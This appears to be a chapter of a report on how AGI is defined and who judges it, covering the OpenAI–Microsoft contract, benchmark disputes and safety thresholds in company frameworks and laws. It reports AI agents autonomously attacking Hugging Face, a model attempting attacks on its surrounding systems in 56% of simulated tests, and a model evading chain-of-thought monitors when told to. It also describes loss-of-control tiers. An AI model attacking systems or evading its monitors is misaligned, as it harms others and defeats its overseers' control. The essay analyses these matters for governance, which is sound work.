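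## Who decides whether AGI has arrived?

Test scores can't show that a system is AGI until someone has chosen a definition and judged whether the system meets it. From 2019 to 2026, a great deal of money depended on that judgement under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and the two companies kept changing how they would make it. In 2026 people also argued over whether two models were already AGI. No money depended directly on those arguments, but the participants still had to agree on a definition and judge whether the models met it.

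### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences would help pay for building AGI, and that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. Willison explains that Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI could therefore sell its earlier technologies without promising AGI to an investor.

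The public could not read the contract's definition until 2026, when the agreement became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's Charter uses almost the same wording, but with the plural "systems". The change to the singular may only be a minor drafting edit, but if OpenAI had built something like Drexler's collection of services, Microsoft could have argued that no single part of it was AGI and that Microsoft's rights should continue.

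In the 2019 public announcement, Brockman said AGI would master more fields of study than any one person could, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This comparison to a tool differed from OpenAI's contract, which required a high degree of autonomy.

Aguilera Briones writes that public reports suggest OpenAI alone would decide whether it had reached AGI. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would free it from Microsoft's rights, while Microsoft had a reason to hope it never would. The vagueness of "most economically valuable work" therefore favoured OpenAI and was a risk for Microsoft.

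### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, in a passage Willison quotes. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older test, so a system would have to both outperform people at most paid work and be able to generate those profits.

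Testimony in the Musk trial helps explain where the figure came from. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a January 2023 Microsoft memo put the company's target return at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. David Schizer, a tax law expert who testified for Musk, said OpenAI would have needed $275 billion to repay all its investors under the 2023 agreement. The Information's figure covers only the earliest investors, which may explain the difference.

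Microsoft's target was also due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Ignoring inflation, $92 billion would become about $191 billion after four years. If the AGI test followed what investors were owed, as the reported wording suggests, the standard for AGI would have doubled in about four years even if what machines could do had not changed.

The test makes sense as protection for an investor. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI was able to pay the full return, and OpenAI got the capital it needed. But profit is a poor measure of whether AI can replace human labour. Suppose 500 million people each pay $240 a year for an assistant that helps them write emails, and a quarter of that revenue is profit. The company makes $30 billion a year and passes $100 billion in total profit in a little over three years, though all its customers may still have the same jobs.

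AI could also replace nearly all office workers without any company making $100 billion. Suppose five companies each sell AI that can do any office job. They compete on price until an hour of AI work costs little more than the computing it uses. Most of the benefit goes to customers, and perhaps none of the five ever makes that much.

Profit is an even weaker indicator of autonomy. The imagined bureau, which delivers each order and stops, could earn as much as the founder, which runs a company for years without approval. Accounts record what customers paid, but not whether a person approved each step.

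The main attraction of a profit figure is that accountants can verify what a company has earned, but the reported test required only the *ability* to generate the money. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If OpenAI had declared AGI before then, the two companies would have had to argue about a sales forecast.

### From a panel to a fixed date

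In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised itself, and Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. Much of Microsoft's position still depended on the result:

| What Microsoft had | Effect of AGI under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and exclusive hosting of the interface (API) that other companies' software uses to reach its models | They would end |
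| A share of OpenAI's revenue | It would end once the panel verified AGI |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | It would end once the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| A licence to use OpenAI's models and products | None. It ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI |

OpenAI presented the last of these as a new concession, but Musk's lawyer told the court that Microsoft's access had included AGI since 2023. It is therefore unclear how much Microsoft stood to lose before the panel existed.

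The revenue share alone gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the share was 20%, so if OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, bringing the panel's verdict forward by one year would save it $10 billion. The panel was a sensible protection because it could reject a premature declaration, so OpenAI could no longer stop the payments just by declaring AGI. But the panel would act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so it couldn't do anything if OpenAI declared AGI too late. OpenAI might have wanted to wait if, for example, governments planned stricter rules for companies that had built AGI.

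The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticizes the companies for publishing no definition, no criteria for the panel and no names. It also notes that both chief executives had recently dismissed the idea, with Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term" and Microsoft's Satya Nadella saying that claiming to have reached an AGI milestone would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Their doubts don't make the contract dishonest, because the clause already existed and the companies needed some way to apply it. The secrecy is harder to defend, because outsiders couldn't judge how independent the panel was without knowing who would choose the experts or what question they would answer.

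Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds based on computing power. These thresholds serve a narrower purpose than deciding whether AGI has arrived, and engineers can measure the computing used to train a model without agreeing on what intelligence is.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. On the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. The public could learn little from this, because the 2019 definition was not yet public and the profit test was known only from press reports. The October reorganisation had also replaced the investors' profit shares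 with ordinary equity. The companies had therefore either kept a test that referred to payments no longer owed to anyone, or already replaced it with something undisclosed.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the terms that depended on the definition of AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI could not end the payments. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that OpenAI could offer its models through rival clouds, and in exchange Microsoft no longer had to share revenue from the OpenAI products it resold.

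Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, read the terms the same way. They are clearly right about the payments. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the companies didn't explain why they made the change or say whether the panel still had a role. In its April announcement, OpenAI also didn't mention the research methods, so Microsoft's access to them may still depend on AGI until 2030.

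The Musk trial did not settle the meaning of AGI either. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so the term came up constantly. But The Information reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. She told them the case was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

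### Ball and Cotra on Claude Opus 4.5

Around the turn of 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. His claim prompted Cotra to propose her self-sufficiency milestone. She disagreed with him in Planned Obsolescence, where she quoted OpenAI's definition, from its Charter, and Wikipedia's, under which AGI matches or surpasses people at "virtually all cognitive tasks". She thought Opus 4.5 met neither.

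So Ball and Cotra used the same definition but disagreed about whether the model met it. Cotra's footnote may explain why. She writes that AI agents already surpass human experts on some one-shot tasks but do worse on long, open-ended projects, because they lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Ball's claim could seem reasonable to someone who thinks of work as a series of one-shot tasks, but it would not to someone who thinks of work as holding a job for a year.

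The benchmark results favour Cotra's view even without considering autonomy. Opus 4.5 failed at 96% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so on any ordinary reading it doesn't outperform people at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's behaviour is weak evidence on the same side. The October terms were still in force in January 2026, so if OpenAI had shared Ball's view of its best models, it could have declared AGI and asked the panel to end the revenue share. It did not, though it may also have wanted to avoid a fight with a shareholder that owned over a quarter of the company.

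Cotra accepted that people had built things that were "pretty general and pretty intelligent". She preferred her own milestone partly because it reveals disagreements that are easy to miss when people use the word AGI. She expected many people who say AGI is already here to find her forecast for a self-sufficient AI population completely crazy.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The argument over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 centred on another kind of definition. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model sees. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models from different companies, and said it was not claiming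 that Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are based on the computer scientist François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks it was not prepared for. A high score is evidence about learning, and only indirect evidence that a system can replace workers or pursue goals without supervision. Aguilera Briones also mentions the common criticism that these benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Marcus could therefore accept both of Astra's scores and still reject the conclusion.

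Which score matters more depends on the definition. An economic definition gives no reason to prefer the lower score, because a firm that wants to replace workers doesn't care whether an ability comes from the model or from the software around it. Someone interested in how well the model itself learns should prefer the score from the standard harness, because the other may reflect help from OpenAI's engineers. But a firm would learn more from the Remote Labor Index than from either score. Astra completed only about a fifth of the projects there, so a near-perfect score on a test of learning evidently doesn't mean a model can do most freelance work.

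### Who writes, certifies and revises

Aguilera Briones argues in his June 2026 paper that more evidence will not end such disputes, because the two sides often count different things as an achievement. His framework gives each definition a rating of low, partial or high on five questions:

- Could competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require ability across very different fields?
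- Does it state what part autonomy plays?
- Does it specify whom or what the system must match?
- Will it mean the same thing in a few years?

He doesn't combine the ratings into a total, since a single number would hide the differences he wants people to see.

The Charter definition gets "partial" on all five. The question about autonomy tests only for clarity, so a definition can require autonomy, exclude it or grade it and still get a high rating. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, gets a high rating because it grades autonomy on a separate scale. Aguilera Briones gives two slightly different reasons for the Charter's rating on this question. In the main text he says that replacing a worker presupposes a position on autonomy that the definition doesn't state. In an appendix he says that the Charter names autonomy but gives no verifiable condition for it. The appendix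 is more accurate, since the definition begins with the words "highly autonomous". An examiner can tell that autonomy matters but not how much is enough. A requirement such as "works for a month without human approval" would settle that.

Aguilera Briones then asks who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who can change the definition. OpenAI wrote the Charter definition and can revise it internally. Nobody has the job of certifying AGI under it, and there is no appeal. OpenAI can benefit from either verdict, because a company may want AGI to seem close when it is raising money and distant when it talks to regulators. He adds that having an interest in a definition doesn't make it wrong.

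The Microsoft contract shows why these questions are worth separating. At first, OpenAI apparently could both write the definition and certify that it had been met. In 2025 the companies gave a panel part of the certifying role, and in 2026 they greatly reduced the consequences of the verdict. Aguilera Briones counts these as two redesigns in seven years. The reported profit test, which he leaves out, would be a third, and it changed the definition rather than who applied it.

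OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate whenever the definition became inconvenient. A government that copies a company's definition into its own rules can't take part in such negotiations, and the company may later revise the wording for its own reasons. Aguilera Briones doesn't think every country should write its own definition, because shared standards let countries compare results and save small states a lot of work. He suggests that a government should at least be able to examine a borrowed definition, challenge it and refuse later changes. A government would need some expert staff to do this, but it wouldn't need its own AI industry.

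Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, so, as he acknowledges, nobody knows whether other people would give the same ratings. He also discloses that his career would benefit if governments adopted his ideas. His questions about who wrote and who certifies a definition depend less on his judgment, because anyone with the documents can check most of the answers.

The framework also rests on the assumption that a definition should reliably establish whether AGI has arrived. A payment clause needs this, because a wrong verdict moves money from one side to the other. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition meant to trigger protective measures should work differently. Those measures have to start early, so it is reasonable to tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a contract.

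## Which capabilities trigger safety measures in company policies and laws?

As of December 2026, most AI company safety policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards, and tie each one to a hazard such as hacking or biological weapons. The main laws start from the amount of computing used to train a model. Companies and governments can apply both kinds of rule without settling what AGI is, and almost none of the safety rules they have adopted take effect when a system becomes AGI. But some thresholds depend on whether AI can replace a certain group of workers, which is also part of economic definitions of AGI, and others depend on whether it can act without human help, which is part of autonomy-based definitions.

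### A promise that depends on a forecast

OpenAI's Charter is the exception because it refers to AGI directly in its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

This trigger depends on a forecast of whether the rival will probably build AGI within about two years, not on a measurement of any existing system. The forecast can change with the definition of AGI. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival's values were good enough, which gives it another way to conclude that the promise doesn't apply.

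### OpenAI's three hazards

OpenAI's working rules are in a separate document. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Each has two thresholds:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
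| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

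If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

Autonomy appears in the Critical column for biology and cybersecurity, where a model can qualify by working without human intervention. The self-improvement row is closer to an economic definition because it compares AI with an employee. But it covers only one occupation at one company, so a model could reach High for self-improvement and still be unable to do most other jobs.

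### Long-range autonomy

An earlier version of the framework tracked "model autonomy" as its own category, which OpenAI split up in April 2025. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, while "long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became research categories, because OpenAI thought nobody had yet worked out in enough detail how they would cause severe harm. A model has long-range autonomy if it can cause one of the High-level harms by carrying out a long series of actions without human direction.

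This ability triggers no safeguards on its own. If a model has it and is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions). A system that could run a freight company for years but was poor at biology, hacking and AI research would reach no threshold. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disliked the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that cybersecurity was the only tracked category in which a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment.

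OpenAI and its critics disagreed about when safeguards were required. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity. Safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping the required protections against misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI replied that these apply only when a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

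The wording supports both readings. The framework's list of safeguards for High cyber ability includes protections against misalignment in large-scale internal use, without mentioning autonomy. But the neighbouring description of the risk concerns models that could get round OpenAI's own monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, then, whether a model needed these protections depended on its long-range autonomy, for which the framework gives no measurable threshold, such as a number of hours.

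The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked on their own for days, so Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this defence no longer held. He and others also thought the models had reached Critical, in which case OpenAI should have halted development. Johnson conceded that the threshold leaves room for dispute, because it requires exploits "of all severity levels". A critic would have to show that the July attack included the most severe kind, such as an exploit that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it thought the models were Critical. On August 7 it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

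### How Astra became Critical

The same announcement concerned GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development and was not involved in the July attack. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

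The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a target but no help with the research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the experts could supervise for safety and check results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. These tests measured autonomy as well as skill, since an expert who ruled out dead ends would have made the work much easier.

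Other evidence was less clear. Irregular, an outside security firm, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold requires success against "hardened" systems but doesn't define the word, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short. It took the more cautious reading, which is appropriate for a rule meant to prevent disasters.

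OpenAI has released models it rates Critical, so in practice the designation mainly determines who gets the dangerous abilities and what protections surround them. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and larger runs for longer, but it restarted its largest paused run on August 28, four days before it announced Astra's designation. It began releasing Astra on September 3, with tighter limits on hacking. In November it also rated a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and that OpenAI released it the same day to a small group of vetted customers.

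OpenAI planned for harm from people misusing Astra and from Astra acting without permission. To test for the second, it placed models in a simulation of the July evaluation that offered chances to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model produces before it answers), and could sometimes evade monitors when told to try. If that trend continues, the absence of attacks in such a test will be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

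Astra scored lower on self-improvement. On a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, it scored 78%, below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. A model can therefore be above the top threshold for one hazard and, on at least one measure, below the lower threshold for another, a difference that a single verdict about AGI would hide.

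### Anthropic's test for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research and development (R&D). The research threshold covers any field where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model meets it in either of two ways:

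- *Substitution*: the company's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five.
- *Acceleration*: AI progress becomes at least twice as fast, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

The substitution test applies an economic definition of AGI to a single profession. Suppose Anthropic's research staff cost $1 billion a year. AI that could do all their work for $4 billion would meet the test, but AI that cost $6 billion would not. Like the later form of Nilsson's employment test, this test depends on what AI could do, so AI could meet it even if the company never used it for that work.

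The acceleration test depends on results, so it can catch a system that the substitution test misses. If AI did 95% of the research work almost instantly and people still did the rest, it would not have replaced the staff, but the work could go up to 20 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

Anthropic defines "twice as fast" as making two years' progress in one. In its example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing grows 9-fold. Over two normal years it grows 81-fold, so progress has doubled when effective computing grows about 81-fold in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because experiments still take time and computing. The new rate must also be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

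It is hard to tell what caused the speed-up. Progress might double because the company bought more chips or hired more people, and nobody can rerun the year without AI to compare. Anthropic therefore asks only whether automation was plausibly a substantial cause. This is a sensible standard for a warning, because waiting for proof could take longer than the acceleration itself. METR's main estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is 1.9 times, just below the twofold threshold.

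OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher. OpenAI gives the example of a generation of progress in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. At double the 2024 pace, a generation would take ten weeks. That could meet Anthropic's test but would fall far short of OpenAI's, unless the company also had a superhuman research agent.

Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold. In March 2025, it separated the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research from the ability to speed up progress dramatically. The current policy has no entry-level trigger, though Anthropic acknowledges it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

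The threshold for misaligned AI is closest to an autonomy-based definition, but it also depends on how people use the system. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions mean the AI could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The same model might meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors, but not in a shop that uses it to answer customers' questions. Because a moderate capacity is enough, the threshold can apply long before a system is AGI under Aguirre's definition or any other.

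The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed too. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, the company plans ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and published risk reports with outside review. It recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. It argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but a well-designed threshold may then have weaker consequences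 than its wording suggests.

### Google DeepMind's thresholds

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, similarly sets "critical capability levels" for AI research and for misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. It also takes a more exploratory approach to models whose reasoning could let them undermine human control. All three companies therefore track AI research separately from other work because of what that research could lead to, which has little to do with how many people it employs.

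### Laws that start from size

GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. But legislatures must decide which companies a rule covers before anyone has tested their models, so these laws use size as their first criterion.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same model, with the same abilities, would therefore exceed the EU threshold but not California's if it were trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

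Training compute is a practical measure because engineers can count it and a developer knows roughly how much a model will use before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to ability. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 5 × 10²⁴. The later model would fall below the European threshold despite being just as capable. Training compute also doesn't show whether a system waits for instructions or acts on its own.

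California adds a revenue threshold. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If two companies own identical models, but one has $400 million in annual revenue and the other has $600 million, only the second has those duties. The threshold makes sense as a way to spare small firms the paperwork, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. OpenAI and Microsoft's $100 billion profit test had a different purpose, because it used money as evidence of whether AGI had arrived.

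New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses revenue to select large developers. Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure aimed at companies that build frontier models.

Once a developer is covered, the rules address particular dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four risks under the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

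The law addresses autonomy through the concept of loss of control. OpenAI defines this as people being unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It includes cases where a model evades its developer's or user's controls, or acts autonomously in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This definition describes behaviour rather than a general level of autonomy, so a regulator could apply it to a system that nobody would call AGI.

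OpenAI then grades the risk in three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. To reach the third tier, it must outperform the most expert people at most complex projects, work alone for extended periods, and be stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. This tier resembles the Charter's definition of AGI, with deception added. A narrow system that was excellent at escaping but poor at everything else wouldn't reach it, which is a weakness in a scale meant to measure loss of control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and may change them substantially.

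### Liability that rises with three properties

Aguirre has proposed a rule, based on his definition of AGI, under which developers' legal liability would increase with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of a system high in all three would face strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would get safe harbours from these harsher rules.

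One advantage is that companies could reduce their liability by choosing a safer design. The developer of a general and highly capable system might leave out the ability to act alone because the system would then be cheaper to insure. Courts would still have to decide how much autonomy is too much, but they could decide after seeing what the system did.

Liability works less well for the worst outcomes. If a company worth $10 billion causes $500 billion of damage, it can pay for at most 2% of it, so its owners have little financial reason to prevent the rest. In a large enough catastrophe, no one may survive to bring a lawsuit. Aguirre's proposal therefore works better alongside thresholds than in place of them.

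### Testing the rules on two systems

Two imagined systems show how differently the rules work. The *desk bureau*, an office-only version of the bureau, can do 90% of paid desk work to a professional standard, but it completes one order at a time and stops after each. The 10% it can't do includes AI research, hacking and advanced biology. The *intruder* finds unknown flaws in well-defended computers, copies itself and carries on without instructions, but it can't do ordinary office work.

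Suppose both run on models trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, each developer earns $2 billion a year, and both follow every company policy described above.

| Rule | What it measures | Desk bureau | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Whether a rival project is close to AGI | Possibly, if desk work is "most" work and "highly autonomous" has its weak meaning | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ability in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI research | No | Yes, Critical in cybersecurity |
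| Anthropic's research threshold | Replacement of research staff, or doubled progress | No | No |
| Anthropic's misalignment threshold | Autonomy and deception, with reliance and access | No | Only if people rely on it and give it sensitive access |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Ability to cause specific harms | Probably not | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Yes | Yes, if it still counts as a general-purpose model |
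| California's SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| New York's RAISE Act | Size of model and developer | From January 2027 | From January 2027, on the same condition |
| Aguirre's proposal | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Raised liability, for generality and intelligence | Raised liability, for autonomy and intelligence |

An economic definition based on desk work would count only the desk bureau as AGI, while the companies' hazard thresholds mostly single out the intruder. The laws cover both, but for reasons unrelated to the difference between them. They regulate general-purpose models, so they might miss the intruder, which does only one thing well. But most such agents are general models with some extra training and tools, as in the July attack, so the laws would usually cover the underlying model.

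Whether the desk bureau meets these policies' thresholds depends on which tenth of the work it can't do. Suppose its developer improves it until it can also do all the work of AI researchers, who were one worker in 10,000 in the earlier example. Its share of desk work hardly changes, but it now meets Anthropic's substitution test and at least OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. These policies depend on which work AI can do, and the total share hardly matters.

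Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue trains the intruder with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations. This version is just as good at hacking but falls below both compute thresholds and the revenue threshold. The European Commission could still designate a smaller general-purpose model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to find out that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies bind only the companies that wrote them, so the start-up has no reason to follow them. Of the rules in the table, only Aguirre's proposal, which nobody has enacted, would clearly apply.

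### What hazard thresholds may miss

The main argument for hazard-specific thresholds is that a model can become dangerous before it is AGI. Astra completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it was far from AGI under any ordinary economic definition when OpenAI designated it Critical. A policy that applied only to AGI would have required no safeguards at that point. Knowing that a model poses a specific hazard also helps its developer choose safeguards, much more than knowing that it is AGI. If a model can break into well-defended computers, for example, its developer can isolate it, restrict who uses it and train it to refuse attacks.

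Capability thresholds cover only hazards that someone has thought of in advance. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Those criteria fit a pandemic or an attack on a power grid much better than gradual disempowerment, where each step may be legal and mild and nobody may recognise the harm until it is too late to reverse. A threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident would never cover it. Anthropic's threshold for fast research comes closer because it reflects concern about the global balance of power, but it doesn't cover a government that no longer needs its citizens' work.

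The thresholds may also miss danger from a combination of ordinary abilities. A system that is fairly good at persuasion, finance and planning, and can work for a year without supervision, might acquire a great deal of influence without meeting any of OpenAI's tracked thresholds, including those for biology and hacking. If long-range autonomy were itself a trigger, OpenAI would at least examine such a system more closely. But that trigger could also flag harmless systems, such as a program that schedules deliveries for a year, and OpenAI would have to define autonomy precisely enough to test it.

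OpenAI is considering a trigger that doesn't depend on recognising any particular ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those aviation and nuclear engineers make. The developer would then have to show that the run is safe, so a hazard that nobody had listed could still delay it. But a safety case's value depends on the people who examine it, and OpenAI accepts that developers can't yet make one as rigorous for AI as for an aircraft.

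A better threshold is less likely to close the gap for the desk bureau. The bureau could change more people's lives than the intruder, but these rules would require little more of its developer than documents, risk assessments and perhaps better insurance. Encryption and monitoring would do little for a country whose office workers had lost their bargaining power. Taxes, pensions and ownership rights might help, but a company's safety team can't provide them. A government could use an economic measure, such as the share of wages paid for work that AI can do, to decide when to start preparing, provided it acted on what AI could do before employers had finished adopting it.
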